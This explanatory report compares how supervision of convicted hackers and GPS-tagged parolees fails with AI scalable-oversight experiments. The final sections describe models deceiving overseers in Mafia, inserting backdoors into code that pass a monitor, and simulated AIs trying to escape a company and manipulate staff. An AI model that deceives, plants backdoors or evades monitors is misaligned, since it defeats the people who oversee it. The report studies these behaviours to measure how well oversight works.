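Police had already arrested Kurtaj over earlier hacks and taken his computer. According to Inquisitr's *GTA VI hacker Arion Kurtaj gets seven years but is freed* (2026), he was staying at a hotel in Bicester, Oxfordshire, because rival hackers had threatened him. He first hacked the financial company Revolut and accessed the records of about 5,000 customers. Two days later he hacked Uber. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that prosecutors put the damage at nearly $3 million. He then broke into Rockstar Games, stole 90 clips of its unfinished game *Grand Theft Auto VI* and threatened to publish the source code. Rockstar said the recovery cost it $5 million.

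Kurtaj got online using consumer devices that the ban had not removed. This took far less skill than the hacking that followed, so the ban failed mainly because he still had access to devices.

The ban may also have failed because nobody checked that Kurtaj obeyed it. Police and the press haven't reported who was supposed to check that he stayed offline, or how often anyone did. A daily search of his room might have stopped him after he hacked Revolut and before he hacked Uber.

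City of London Police arrested Kurtaj a couple of days after the game footage appeared online, with help from the FBI and Britain's national cybercrime unit, according to TechSpot. The Record's *British court convicts two teen Lapsus$ members of hacking tech firms* adds that investigators traced the hacks through email and Telegram accounts that he and a co-defendant had allegedly used to boast about them. Police caught him by investigating the new crimes after the damage was done, and nothing suggests that a bail check uncovered the breach.

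Kurtaj's skill mattered more for how much harm he did once he was online than for getting online. An ordinary person who breaks an internet ban might watch films or message friends, while Kurtaj cost companies millions of dollars. A capability gap can make each missed breach more harmful, even if the overseer doesn't miss more of them.

His barrister asked the jury whether someone with so little education could be the "highly intelligent, competent genius" the prosecution described, according to William's *Teen hacked Uber and Revolut during cyber crime spree, jury finds*. The sentencing judge, Patricia Lees, considered him a high risk to the public because of his "skill in gaining unfettered access to computers", according to The Star's *Teen who leaked ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ as part of Lapsus$ gang* (2023). His record supports her view that he was dangerous, but the hotel episode is weak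 evidence of any special skill at gaining access.

### Hospital, prison and release

Psychiatrists found Kurtaj unfit to stand trial, so in August 2023 a jury decided only whether he had committed the acts. It found he had committed 12 offences, including a refusal to give police the password to his phone. In December, Lees sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely.

A court lifted the hospital order in January 2026, and Kurtaj moved to prison to await a new trial. On 16 November, before any trial took place, he pleaded guilty to fraud, four computer misuse offences and an offence under the Prisons Act. A week later Mr Justice Turner sentenced him to seven years, but released him on licence the same day because he had already spent so long in hospital and prison.

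Inquisitr also reports that staff caught Kurtaj with a mobile phone in prison, after he had texted the police and posted updates on Snapchat. Prisons restrict devices much more tightly than any bail condition can, and Kurtaj still got one. But many prisoners with no technical training obtain phones, and he hardly tried to hide his.

### The co-defendant's order

Kurtaj's co-defendant was 17 when the same court sentenced him for fraud, blackmail and computer misuse. City of London Police said he received a youth rehabilitation order, a community sentence for people under 18. It included 18 months of supervision, three months of which involved intensive supervision and surveillance. TechPowerUp reported that the order also banned him from using VPNs.

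This order seemed better designed than Kurtaj's bail because its VPN ban still let him study and work online, and it put people in charge of supervising him. If he had stayed out of trouble, the two cases would have supported narrow restrictions and close human supervision.

Kurtaj's co-defendant probably hacked again while still under his youth rehabilitation order. In July 2026, Turner sentenced Thalha Jubair, 20, and Owen Flowers, 18, to five and a half years each for hacking Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's public transport, from 31 August to 3 September 2024. Jubair was under an 18-month youth rehabilitation order at the time, according to the sentencing remarks in *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026). *‘Selfish Bravado’ Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the order dated from 2023 and was for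 offences connected to Lapsus$. Jubair's age, the year and the sentence all match those of Kurtaj's co-defendant, so they are probably the same person, though neither Turner nor Poireault says so.

If they are, the three months of intensive supervision would have ended around March 2024, about five months before the attack. The case would then show that the order as a whole failed to stop him, but not that he could defeat intensive supervision. It is also unclear whether the VPN ban was still in force in August, or whether he broke it.

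Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack* says that Jubair's order "went largely ignored", but doesn't explain how anyone knew this. Krebs (2026) reported that US prosecutors accuse Jubair and other members of the hacking group Scattered Spider of 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, a period that includes his entire order. No court has tried those allegations.

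Police charged Jubair over the TfL attack in September 2025. An 18-month order made in 2023 must have expired by the end of June 2025, so a count of charges brought while it was in force would not include that attack. An evasion rate for hackers measured on the last day of supervision is likely to be too low, because complex investigations take a long time.

### Good at hacking, bad at hiding

Flowers was also under restriction during the TfL attack. He was on bail over ransomware attacks on American companies, for which he remains under investigation. When police arrested him at home on 6 September 2024, three days after the TfL attack ended, he was hacking two US healthcare organisations.

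Turner described the TfL attack as highly sophisticated and said that the pair had covered their tracks. Yet much of what Turner knew about it came from videos that Flowers had recorded and kept on his own computer. Flowers had also been broadcasting his progress to a small audience of fellow enthusiasts. According to Computer Weekly, police made a breakthrough on Jubair when he ordered a takeaway with gift vouchers bought through a cryptocurrency account they had already linked to the group.

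Someone can be very good at breaking into companies but careless about being identified. Kurtaj boasted, and Turner thought that "selfish bravado" was the main motive of the other two. A hacker who wants admirers has to tell people what he did, and so loses much of the advantage that skill might give him over an overseer. Hackers who want only money and keep quiet may be much harder to catch.

Hacking differs from possessing illegal images because the victim often notices and calls the police. Let *s* be the chance that a supervisor discovers a breach, and *v* the chance that a victim's report leads police to the person responsible. If the two are independent,

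chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *v*).

With invented values of 5% for *s* and 60% for *v*, police or supervisors discover 62% of hacks, but only 5% of breaches that have no victim, such as reading a forum. A probation service that judged itself by its record of catching hackers who attack companies would badly overestimate how well it enforces the ban. Those discoveries also come too late to prevent the harm, which for TfL included £29 million in losses and recovery costs, according to the National Crime Agency.

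After his arrest, Flowers was again released on bail under strict conditions, and police twice caught him breaching them. The agency said in June 2026 that the breaches occurred in March and May 2025, while Poireault dates the first to October 2024 and says Flowers received a formal warning in March. At least one breach concerned his use of devices. These are the only breaches in the three cases that overseers may have found by checking compliance. It isn't clear from the published accounts how police found them or whether there were others.

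### What a low risk score means

Kurtaj, Jubair and Flowers are known because they caused enormous damage. Harbinson and Selzer (2019) studied a much broader group, 813 people under US federal supervision for cyber offences, and found that most scored as low risk.

A risk score places a person in a group and predicts what share of that group will later have a recorded outcome, usually a new arrest or a revocation. Researchers build these scores from characteristics that went with that outcome in the past, typically a long criminal record, unemployment, drug use and friends who commit crimes. Most cyber offenders apparently have few of these characteristics.

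The finding is good evidence against assuming that every convicted hacker is like Kurtaj. Jubair had 22 previous convictions and had been offending since he was 14, which would be very unusual in a low-risk group. Flowers is an exception, because he had no previous convictions when he attacked TfL.

But a score that predicts recorded outcomes has the same problem as a count of recorded breaches, because it misses people who aren't caught. A tool may correctly predict that 5% of a low-risk group will be arrested within a year, but if police arrest only one reoffender in ten, half of the group has reoffended.

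Skill might even lower a person's risk score. A programmer with a degree, a steady job and a clean record looks safe on most of the usual measures, but the abilities that earned the degree could also help conceal a breach. If an agency checks low-risk people less often, it will find fewer of their breaches, and the low score will look accurate.

The score also predicts how likely a new offence is, with little or no allowance for how much damage it would do. If one low-risk hacker in a thousand did £29 million of damage, the expected damage would be £29,000 per person, which might justify more supervision than their low scores alone would.

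Breach rates would be more useful than scores, but neither British nor American authorities appear to publish them for hackers under internet restrictions. Harbinson and Selzer's result therefore cannot be checked against what these hackers went on to do.

### Serious Crime Prevention Orders

Since his release, Kurtaj has probably been under a Serious Crime Prevention Order, a civil order that lets a court restrict someone involved in serious crime for up to five years. Breaching it is a criminal offence. The Jerusalem Post's *GTA 6 hacker released from custody on day of seven-year sentencing* says his order lasts five years and bars him from the messaging services Telegram and Discord, but on the day of the sentence Inquisitr found it unclear whether the court had already made the order or the police were still seeking it.

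An order like this restricts Kurtaj less than a total ban would, and he has more to gain from obeying it. It might also keep him away from the people who drew him into hacking. In 2023, Lees worried that other hackers would entice him into further crimes. But Telegram accounts helped investigators identify him, so if the order pushes him to a service the police know less well, they could find his next offence harder to trace.

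Courts punish people for breaching these orders. City of London Police's *Serial fraudster sentenced to two years in prison* (2026) describes a man who admitted a breach and a new fraud after he tried to claim on his travel insurance. He was not a hacker, and an investigation of a new crime again led to the conviction. The police don't appear to publish how many orders restrict computer use or how often people breach them.

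Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* reports that police chiefs want broader orders. They said that Serious Crime Prevention Orders don't apply to offenders under 18, and that some computer misuse offences don't count as serious crime. In May 2026 the government proposed Cyber Crime Risk Orders to fill these gaps. Ollie Shaw, a City of London Police commander, called the result a "digital prison", because courts could limit the devices and services available to someone convicted or suspected of cybercrime.

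One of the new compulsory orders might have put Flowers under supervision almost a year before the TfL attack. In October 2023, when he was about 16, police visited him over hoax emergency calls and offered him a programme meant to steer him towards legal uses of his skills. He declined, and they had no obvious way to make him take part.

A lack of legal power explains the other failures less convincingly. Kurtaj was already banned from the internet, and Jubair was already under a court order. Unless someone regularly checks what a person has in his room, a new order would do little more than create another offence to charge him with afterwards.

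### What one failure can prove

Kurtaj's three hacks show only that his ban did not prevent every hack; it may still have prevented others. Suppose that, of 100 skilled hackers, 40 would commit a serious hack without a ban and 20 would with one. The ban would prevent half of the serious hacks, but any of the remaining 20 could become as famous as Kurtaj's.

Even a very reliable ban would occasionally fail if courts used it often enough. If each person has the same independent chance *p* of committing a serious hack, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical group as large as Harbinson and Selzer's.

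| Share who commit a serious hack under a ban | Expected number among 813 people | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 56% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 98% |
| 5% | 41 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 407 | Almost 100% |

People are therefore almost as likely to hear about one spectacular failure if bans fail once in 200 cases as if they fail half the time. Such a failure shows that bans can fail, which few people doubted.

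The co-defendant is better evidence, because anyone who had read about the trial in December 2023 could have picked him as a case before knowing what he would do next. If he is Jubair, he went on to commit a serious hack within nine months. That would be surprising if only 5% of people like him did so, but not if half did. One case can't establish the rate, and his supervision order allowed him to go online, but the result suggests that restrictions often fail with young people who are deeply involved in a hacking group. It is much weaker evidence about the low-risk majority of cyber offenders.

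Hackers who obey their restrictions seldom make the news, but Kevin Mitnick, perhaps the best-known American hacker of the 1990s, was famous enough to be an exception. While on supervised release for an earlier conviction, he had broken into a telephone company's voicemail system, and he then spent more than two years as a fugitive. After another prison sentence, he began three years of supervised release in January 2000, under tight restrictions on computers and the internet. He completed it in January 2003 without returning to prison.

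Mitnick may have committed breaches that nobody discovered. But he was no less skilled during his second period of supervision, so skill alone can't explain why the first failed and the second apparently worked. By 2000 he was in his late thirties, had spent about five years in custody and knew that many people were watching him.

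## GPS tagging, where outcomes have been measured

A single case like Kevin Mitnick's can't show how much difference supervision made, but a comparison group can help. Researchers have rarely had one for monitoring software, but they have for location tags.

A GPS tag, usually worn on the ankle, finds the wearer's location from satellite signals and sends it to a monitoring centre. Depending on its settings, it sends an alert when the wearer enters a forbidden area, leaves home during a curfew, tampers with the strap or lets the battery run low.

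Breaking a curfew or forgetting to charge a tag's battery takes no technical skill. If overseers often fail to deal with such breaches, the capability gap can't be the main reason.

### California's tagged parolees

California began tagging high-risk sex offenders on parole in 2005, and voters passed a law the next year requiring all sex offenders to wear a tag for life. *Monitoring High-Risk Sex Offenders With GPS Technology* (Gies, Gainey and colleagues, 2012) compared 258 tagged parolees with 258 untagged ones. All of them had left prison between January 2006 and March 2009 and were rated high-risk on the Static-99, a standard test of the risk of reoffending.

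The researchers used propensity score matching because tags were not assigned at random. This method uses recorded characteristics to estimate each person's chance of being tagged, then matches tagged people with untagged people who had a similar chance. The two groups had similar criminal histories, with an average of 17 earlier arrests in the tagged group and 18 in the untagged group.

Over the following year, 68 of the untagged parolees (26%) were arrested at least once, against 37 of the tagged ones (14%). After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that an untagged parolee who had not yet been arrested was more than twice as likely as a tagged one to be arrested at any given time. By the same measure, untagged parolees were nearly three times as likely to have a sex-related parole violation and 38% more likely to be returned to custody.

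These results are surprising because closer supervision usually uncovers more violations, as it did in the nine-state probation experiment. Either the tagged parolees behaved better or their agents caught a smaller share of the violations. GPS agents may have missed violations that a home visit would have revealed, since by one estimate they spent 44% of their time tracking movements and only 12% in the field. But to explain the whole difference in sex-related violations, they would have had to catch these at only about a third of the usual rate.

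Arrests depend less on parole agents, but tags may still affect arrest numbers because police can use location records to place someone at a crime scene or rule them out. An English scheme for tagging thieves and burglars avoided an estimated 16,000 unnecessary arrests by ruling out suspects. Some of the fall in California's arrests could therefore reflect fewer mistaken arrests rather than fewer crimes.

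The matching also left some differences between the groups. In the tagged group, 21% were in their fifties, compared with 10% of the untagged group, and older people tend to reoffend less. This probably matters little, because even if none of the 28 extra people in their fifties would have been arrested without a tag, that would explain only about 3 points of the 12-point difference. A more serious problem is that the groups received different amounts of ordinary supervision. The researchers tried to adjust for this, but about a quarter of the supervision records were missing, so they had to estimate those values.

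Supervision cost $35.96 per person per day with GPS and $27.45 without it. At those prices, tagging 100 people for a year would add about $311,000. If the study's estimate is right, about 12 fewer of them would be arrested, at an added cost of roughly $26,000 for each person who avoids arrest. Keeping one person in a California prison for a year cost about $47,000.

### Other comparisons

A smaller comparison, based on California's pilot in San Diego, followed 94 tagged high-risk sex offenders and 91 untagged ones for a year. The untagged group were on specialised caseloads with intensive supervision, which makes this a better test of what the tag itself adds. Tagged parolees were less likely to be found guilty of a new crime or of failing to register their address, and marginally less likely to abscond. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed smaller effects or exaggerated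 the ones it found.

In a much larger Florida study, Bales and colleagues (2010) compared about 5,000 people under electronic monitoring with more than 260,000 who were not, and estimated that monitoring cut the risk of failing supervision by 31%. The study covered many kinds of offender, so its result is not specific to sex offenders, but it relied on statistical adjustment instead of random assignment.

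Government evaluations in England and Wales also linked tagging to less reoffending, according to *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. GPS tags were associated with reoffending that was about 7 percentage points lower for some crimes, such as theft and robbery. Radio-frequency tags, which detect only whether someone is at home, were associated with reductions of about 8 points for people with suspended sentences and 11 points for those with community orders. A separate evaluation based on court reconvictions found smaller differences for radio-frequency tags.

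The tag that collects more information was not associated with a larger reduction, although the groups were too different for a fair comparison. Much of the benefit may come from the curfew, or from knowing somebody could be watching. The benefit may also end when the tag comes off. The National Institute of Justice's *Individuals Convicted of a Sex Offense Who Are Monitored by GPS* (2013) cites at least one earlier study in which people did as badly as everyone else once GPS monitoring ended.

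### Alerts caused by equipment

Sex offenders on GPS tags in California set off 1.5 million alerts in 2009 and 2010, according to the National Institute of Justice. About 4,800 were tagged at the start of that period and about 7,000 by August 2011, so each person set off an alert every two or three days on average. An agent supervising 20 people would have received six to nine alerts a day.

Like RemoteCOM's keyword alerts, many of these alerts could have innocent causes. For example, a tag may lose its signal for a few minutes because the wearer is in a basement. In Arizona, Armstrong and Freeman (2011) found that most alerts from tagged sex offenders came from equipment problems rather than misconduct. In a review for the UK's Ministry of Justice, software errors accounted for only 3% to 10% of alerts in England and Wales. But software errors are a narrower category than equipment problems,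 because a lost signal or a flat battery need not involve faulty software.

Of the California agents who answered a survey, 89% said GPS took more time than traditional supervision. In 2011 the state began using two monitoring centres, run by the companies that supplied the tags, to handle technical alerts and forward the serious ones to agents. Gies and colleagues supported the change and recommended a limit of 20 parolees per agent.

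Agents also did not use the equipment fully. A tag can raise an alert about a school only if someone has marked it as a forbidden area, yet only about half of agents said they always or frequently discussed such areas with parolees.

### Missing tags and late warnings in England and Wales

*Electronic monitoring in practice*, an October 2026 report by the police and probation inspectorates, counted 27,847 people under electronic monitoring in England and Wales. Serco, a private contractor, fits the tags and reports possible breaches. Police handle breaches of court bail, and probation officers handle breaches by most people released from prison or serving sentences in the community.

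Tags can't detect anything until someone fits them. U.K. inspectors examined 180 cases and judged that only 55% of GPS and radio-frequency tags had been fitted promptly, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late*. About one person in five waited more than two weeks for a tag. The inspectors blamed missed appointments, mistakes in setting up the monitoring, poor communication and fragmented computer systems.

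Serco could meet its target without fitting a tag, because the target was based on visits. In February 2026 it made its two visits on time in at least 95% of cases, but fitted a tag in only 62%. The following month, the prison and probation service was reviewing about 8,900 cases in which someone had an active tagging order but no recorded tag. That was 24% of everyone who was supposed to have one, though some of the orders should already have been closed.

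When a tag does report a breach, officials may not get the details until a day or two later. Serco groups breaches into 24-hour periods that start at 7 a.m., and its contract requires it to send the evidence by noon on the day after a period ends. That allows between 29 and 53 hours, depending on when the breach occurred. A few very high-risk cases have shorter deadlines. Serco took about 20 hours on average in February 2026, which is still far longer than someone needs to go out and attack a former partner.

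In most months between August 2024 and July 2025, Serco sent fewer than half of its breach notifications on time. By April 2026, after a change of leadership and financial penalties, it was meeting its notification deadlines more than 95% of the time. The people wearing the tags had presumably not become less skilled, so the improvement came from the overseer.

### Breaches that officials knew about

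Responding to alerts is the weakest part of the English system, as far as its records show. The Ministry of Justice's review estimated that tags generate between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year. Staff check all of them, but send only 10% to 50% to the police or probation as a "breach pack", a set of documents describing what happened. Only 20% to 27% of those packs have a recorded outcome, and in nearly half of those the outcome is "no further action".

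The table shows what those percentages imply for every 100 alerts.

| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Sent to officials as a breach pack | 10 | 50 |
| Outcome recorded | 2 | 14 |
| Recorded outcome other than "no further action" | 1 | 7 |

The government can't say how many known breaches lead to enforcement. The National Audit Office found that nobody routinely reports the share of breaches that receive a response or how long officials take to respond. Officials may have acted on some breaches without recording it, and many alerts don't warrant action. Police forces have no target response time, but national probation guidance requires administrators to prompt an officer if a breach has no recorded outcome after five days.

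Police and probation officers said they lacked the staff to respond promptly. The probation service was short of about 2,200 full-time staff in March 2026. Police also complained that when they brought someone back to court for breaching bail, judges often imposed the same conditions again. The auditors couldn't check how often this happened because no one routinely analyses the court results.

On a visit to one police force, the auditors saw breaches ranging from technical faults to long periods when high-risk offenders were unmonitored. Officers often appeared to treat them alike. The Metropolitan Police is now piloting a policy that distinguishes between breaches, according to Black Country Radio's *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches*. Officers still review every notification but don't act on curfew or battery breaches of less than an hour unless they have concerns about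 risk. The force was dealing with more than 100 tag breaches a day and expected the pilot to reduce the number needing police action by more than 15%.

This is a sensible use of limited time and may help officers reach dangerous people sooner. But the pilot has been in the news, so people on bail can learn which breaches police are likely to ignore.

### Slow response, faulty equipment or skilled offenders?

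These figures don't show exactly how much each problem contributed, because some count people, some count alerts and others count breach packs. Still, weak response and missing tags appear to matter more than faulty equipment. At least 73% of breach packs had no recorded outcome, and in early 2026 Serco failed to fit 38% of adults' tags within two visits. Software errors accounted for at most 10% of alerts and mainly wasted staff time.

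There is little sign that offenders' technical ability contributed much to the problems with tagging. Some people refused a tag or were out when Serco called, but neither takes any expertise. Most of the other problems the auditors and inspectors described were failures of administration, staffing or communication between agencies.

However, someone who could make a tag report a false location would set off no alert, so these records would miss the most skilled offenders. The California study offers a partial check, because police can arrest a person whose tag shows nothing wrong. If many parolees had offended while faking their locations, arrests would probably not have fallen by nearly half. A few experts among the 258 would hardly have changed that result, though. The researchers found no evidence that GPS worked better for some types of sex offender or levels of risk than for others,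 but they didn't compare people by technical skill.

Tags appear to reduce offending even though officials act on so few alerts. The comparisons and the response figures come mostly from different places, and California's agents may have responded more reliably than English officials do. Tags may also deter people who overestimate how closely anyone is watching, which is the "perception of containment" that McDaniel wanted officers to create. If so, the deterrent could weaken as wearers discover how often alerts bring no response.

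### What a tag cannot see

A tag shows where people are but not what they do online, so someone can keep a curfew and breach an internet restriction without the tag detecting it. A tag would have shown Arion Kurtaj in his hotel while he hacked three companies. Sam Bankman-Fried was wearing an ankle monitor when he messaged a potential witness.

The fall in arrests among California's tagged parolees is therefore weak evidence about what monitoring software would achieve. Skill may also matter more with software, because a skilled person has more opportunity to disguise online activity than to hide a visit to a school from a GPS tag.

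The problem of response is more likely to carry over, because software alerts also need someone with the time and authority to act on them. If an agency bought better monitoring software without providing such staff, it could detect more breaches and still stop few of them.

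## Experiments that vary the gap between AI overseers and AI systems

With AI systems, researchers can replace a weaker model with a stronger one, keep the overseer the same, and count the breaches the overseer misses. They could not make a group of human offenders more skilled to see whether their officers then caught fewer breaches.

Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

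### Debates in front of a weaker judge

Much of the early work concerned debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Even when the judge cannot check a claim directly, they can still notice when one debater exposes a flaw in the other's argument, so the overseer in effect uses one strong model to check another.

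By 2024 several teams, including Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, had tried this with language models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) summarises those two studies as finding that a judge can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger model. But the earlier work covered only a few models and did not systematically compare judges, so it could show that debate helped but not how fast the benefit shrinks as the capability gap grows.

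Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, made a different criticism, that experiments designed around debate provide little evidence about other methods. They proposed comparing methods by how much better a model scores when it tells the truth than when it deceives. They had tried this measure only on debate, as a demonstration.

### Two ratings for every model

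Engels and colleagues at MIT varied the gap much more widely. They tested 14 language models, ranging from small, weak ones to the best-known chatbots of early 2025, in four games where one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. Nearly every model played both roles against nearly every other model.

A model may be good at spotting deception and bad at deceiving, so each one received two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. An Elo rating is a score, taken from chess, whose differences predict how often one player beats another. The chance that the overseer wins is

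*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − overseer)/400)),

where "opponent" and "overseer" stand for the two ratings. The number 400 is a chess convention.

| Overseer's rating compared with the opponent's | Chance that the overseer wins |
|---|---|
| 400 higher | 91% |
| 200 higher | 76% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 100 lower | 36% |
| 200 lower | 24% |
| 400 lower | 9% |
| 800 lower | 1% |

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used separate Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The 14 models' Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377.

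They expected skill at a game to follow general ability in three stages. Below some level, a model can't play at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises with general ability, roughly in a straight line. Eventually the model plays as well as the game allows, and further ability adds nothing. If *g* is general ability, the rising part starts at *g*₁ and ends at *g*₂, and *α* is its slope, then

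task rating = lowest rating, if *g* is below *g*₁;
task rating = lowest rating + *α*(*g* − *g*₁), if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂;
task rating = highest rating, if *g* is above *g*₂.

They tested this on a counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings showed all three stages, with some irregularities among the weakest models. A far more intelligent model can't play better than one that has already found the winning method.

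A plateau like this would help an overseer, because a supervised party on the plateau gains nothing from becoming more capable. The slope below the plateau matters just as much. It measures how much general ability helps with the opponent's particular task, so it determines how much a given capability gap weakens oversight, if at all. In a hypothetical game, an overseer has a 100-point lead in task rating over an opponent of equal general ability, which means it wins 64% of the time. Against an opponent whose general ability is 400 points higher, the overseer's chance of winning falls to 15% if each point of general ability adds a full point to the opponent's task rating. The chance falls to 50% if each point adds a quarter of a point, and stays at 64% if it adds nothing.

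### Results of the four games

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify and vote out one hidden enemy before the enemy eliminates too many of them. In debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after hearing both sides. In the backdoor code task, the overseer inspects a program for hidden code that makes it fail in a situation the opponent chose. In the wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from a fictional company, and a monitor tries to stop it.

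| Game | Opponent's rating as its general ability rises | Overseer's rating as its general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster |
| Debate | Flat | Rises |
| Backdoor code | Rises steeply | Nearly flat |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises |

As the supervised party becomes more capable, an overseer of fixed ability should do worse in Mafia and backdoor code, but about equally well in debate and the wargames. If both sides improve at the same pace, the overseer does increasingly well in every game except backdoor code.

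Debate looks best for overseers, but the experiment's design explains part of that result. The same model supplied both debaters, so a more persuasive liar always faced a more persuasive opponent. For this reason, Engels and colleagues said they expected stronger debaters to make little difference to the judge's success. The result suggests that a weak judge can cope with strong debaters if one of them is arguing for the truth, but the experiment didn't test a judge who faces a strong liar alone. Three of the four sets of 20 questions showed broadly the same pattern, but on the fourth, which had yes-or-no questions, stronger judges did hardly any better than weaker ones.

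The wargames results depend heavily on a third model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrated every game. Each game lasted five simulated months. Every month the AI and its monitor each submitted five actions to the narrator, which wrote what happened and, at the end, decided whether the AI had escaped. The same fictional scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the transcripts as the person the AI was trying to manipulate, which suggests the narrator was drawing on stock material. Strong and weak models also used much the same mix of strategies, which Engels and colleagues thought might explain why the stronger ones did not escape more often. If the narrator turned most plans into familiar stories, that could have hidden a real difference in skill between opponents.

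Even the flat line is somewhat uncertain. Engels and colleagues' blog post, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, says the opponents' ratings in the wargames rise with general ability, but more slowly and less regularly than the monitors'. Each pair of models played 50 games, so chance alone could easily move a pair's result by 10 percentage points.

Mafia is the clearest case of what officers fear about skilled offenders. More capable models hid better among the villagers, so villagers of fixed ability lost more often. But general ability helped the villagers more than it helped the enemy. Engels and colleagues tested only games with five villagers and one enemy, and cautioned that other arrangements might scale differently.

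### More backdoors, not better-hidden ones

In backdoor code, the opponents' ratings rose steeply while the overseers' barely moved. This seems to be the strongest support for the worry about capable opponents, but a closer look at the results changes that interpretation.

To win a round, a model had to alter a program so that it still passed its original tests, failed in the chosen situation and escaped the overseer's notice. Many models failed before the overseer was involved because their altered programs didn't work as intended. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but overseers were no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a more capable model had written it.

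In the terms used for offenders, greater capability increased the number of breaches but barely changed the detection rate. Suppose a weak model produces 20 working backdoors in 100 attempts, a strong model produces 60, and an overseer catches 70% of each. The overseer misses 6 of the weak model's backdoors and 18 of the strong model's. The strong model therefore wins three times as often and gets a higher rating, although it is no better at hiding backdoors. Similarly, Arion Kurtaj's skill did more to increase the harm he caused once he was online than to help him get online.

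A selection effect may distort this comparison. Weak models produce working backdoors only for the programs they can manage, while strong models also produce them for harder programs. If backdoors are easier to spot in the harder programs, stronger models could be better at concealment and still have the same share caught. Comparing backdoors that different models wrote for the same program would settle this.

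The game was also easier for overseers than real inspections are. Engels and colleagues noted that the backdoors were often obvious to human readers, and that real attacks can be spread across many files. Even the strongest opponents could not do much better than 50% against the weakest overseers. As they describe the scoring, an overseer is not penalized for false alarms, so a model that called every program suspicious would never lose. A company that checks thousands of harmless programs a day could not use such an overseer, because it would flag all of them.

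The four games led Engels and colleagues to recommend forms of oversight where the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from added capability than the opponent does. Judge Kaplan's order limiting Sam Bankman-Fried's laptop to approved websites gave the overseer a starting advantage by making the task easier, without requiring a cleverer overseer.

### Overseeing in a chain

A weak overseer might also supervise a much stronger model indirectly. In chained oversight, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat more capable one. If that succeeds, the second model becomes trusted and oversees a still more capable one, and so on up to the target model. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier, but more of them have to succeed.

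A hypothetical game shows how these effects balance. Each point of general ability adds one point to a model's game rating in either role. The target is 400 points above the starting overseer in general ability, but both have a game rating of 1,000. If oversight takes a single step, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning.

Adding a model halfway between the starting overseer and the target, 200 points from each in general ability, splits the oversight into two steps. The model's rating is 800 as an opponent, 200 points below the target's, and 1,200 as an overseer, 200 points above the starting overseer's. The overseer therefore has a 200-point lead and a 76% chance of success at each step, and the chance that both steps succeed is 57.7%.

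| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |

Two steps are best here, but the gain is modest and exists only because the game strongly favours overseers. An overseer with the same general ability as its opponent would have a 400-point lead and win 91% of the time. If equally able opponents were evenly matched instead, the target's rating would be 1,400, and a single step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is always best in that case, so a chain doesn't improve oversight when the overseer has no natural advantage.

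They also found, counterintuitively, that if the difference in task ratings stays fixed, a larger gap in general ability makes chained oversight easier. In the example above, raising the general gap from 400 to 800 points while keeping both task ratings at 1,000 raises the best chance of success from 58% to 88%, using five steps. A target that needs so much general ability to reach a rating of 1,000 must be poor at the game for its intelligence, and the less capable intermediate models in the chain are even worse at it. In practice, though, a more capable target usually has a higher task rating too, which lowers the chain's chance of success.

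### Success rates for a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to the lines they had fitted for the four games. They estimated the following for a target 400 points above the starting overseer in general ability, with the best number of steps:

| Game | Chance that chained oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

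The wargames figure is close to the 9% in the table of Elo ratings only by coincidence. That 9% describes a 400-point gap in skill at the game, while these estimates start from a 400-point gap in general ability and convert it into game ratings.

Debate's apparent lead means little, because a judge who guesses picks the right side half the time, and 51.7% is less than 2 points better than that. Engels and colleagues say that random players almost never win the other three games, but this seems doubtful for Mafia. If every day's vote removes one player at random, the villagers win between 38% and 47% of games, depending on whether the game starts with a day or a night. The 13.5% estimate would then mean that the mafia misleads the villagers into doing much worse than chance. That is possible, but the fitted lines may also not hold when extrapolated that far.

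The estimates extend beyond the data, because the most and least capable of the 14 models were only 274 points apart and no overseer faced an opponent 400 points above it. The calculation also assumes that neither side's skill levels off. The estimates would be too pessimistic if opponents' skill levelled off, and too optimistic if overseers' skill did.

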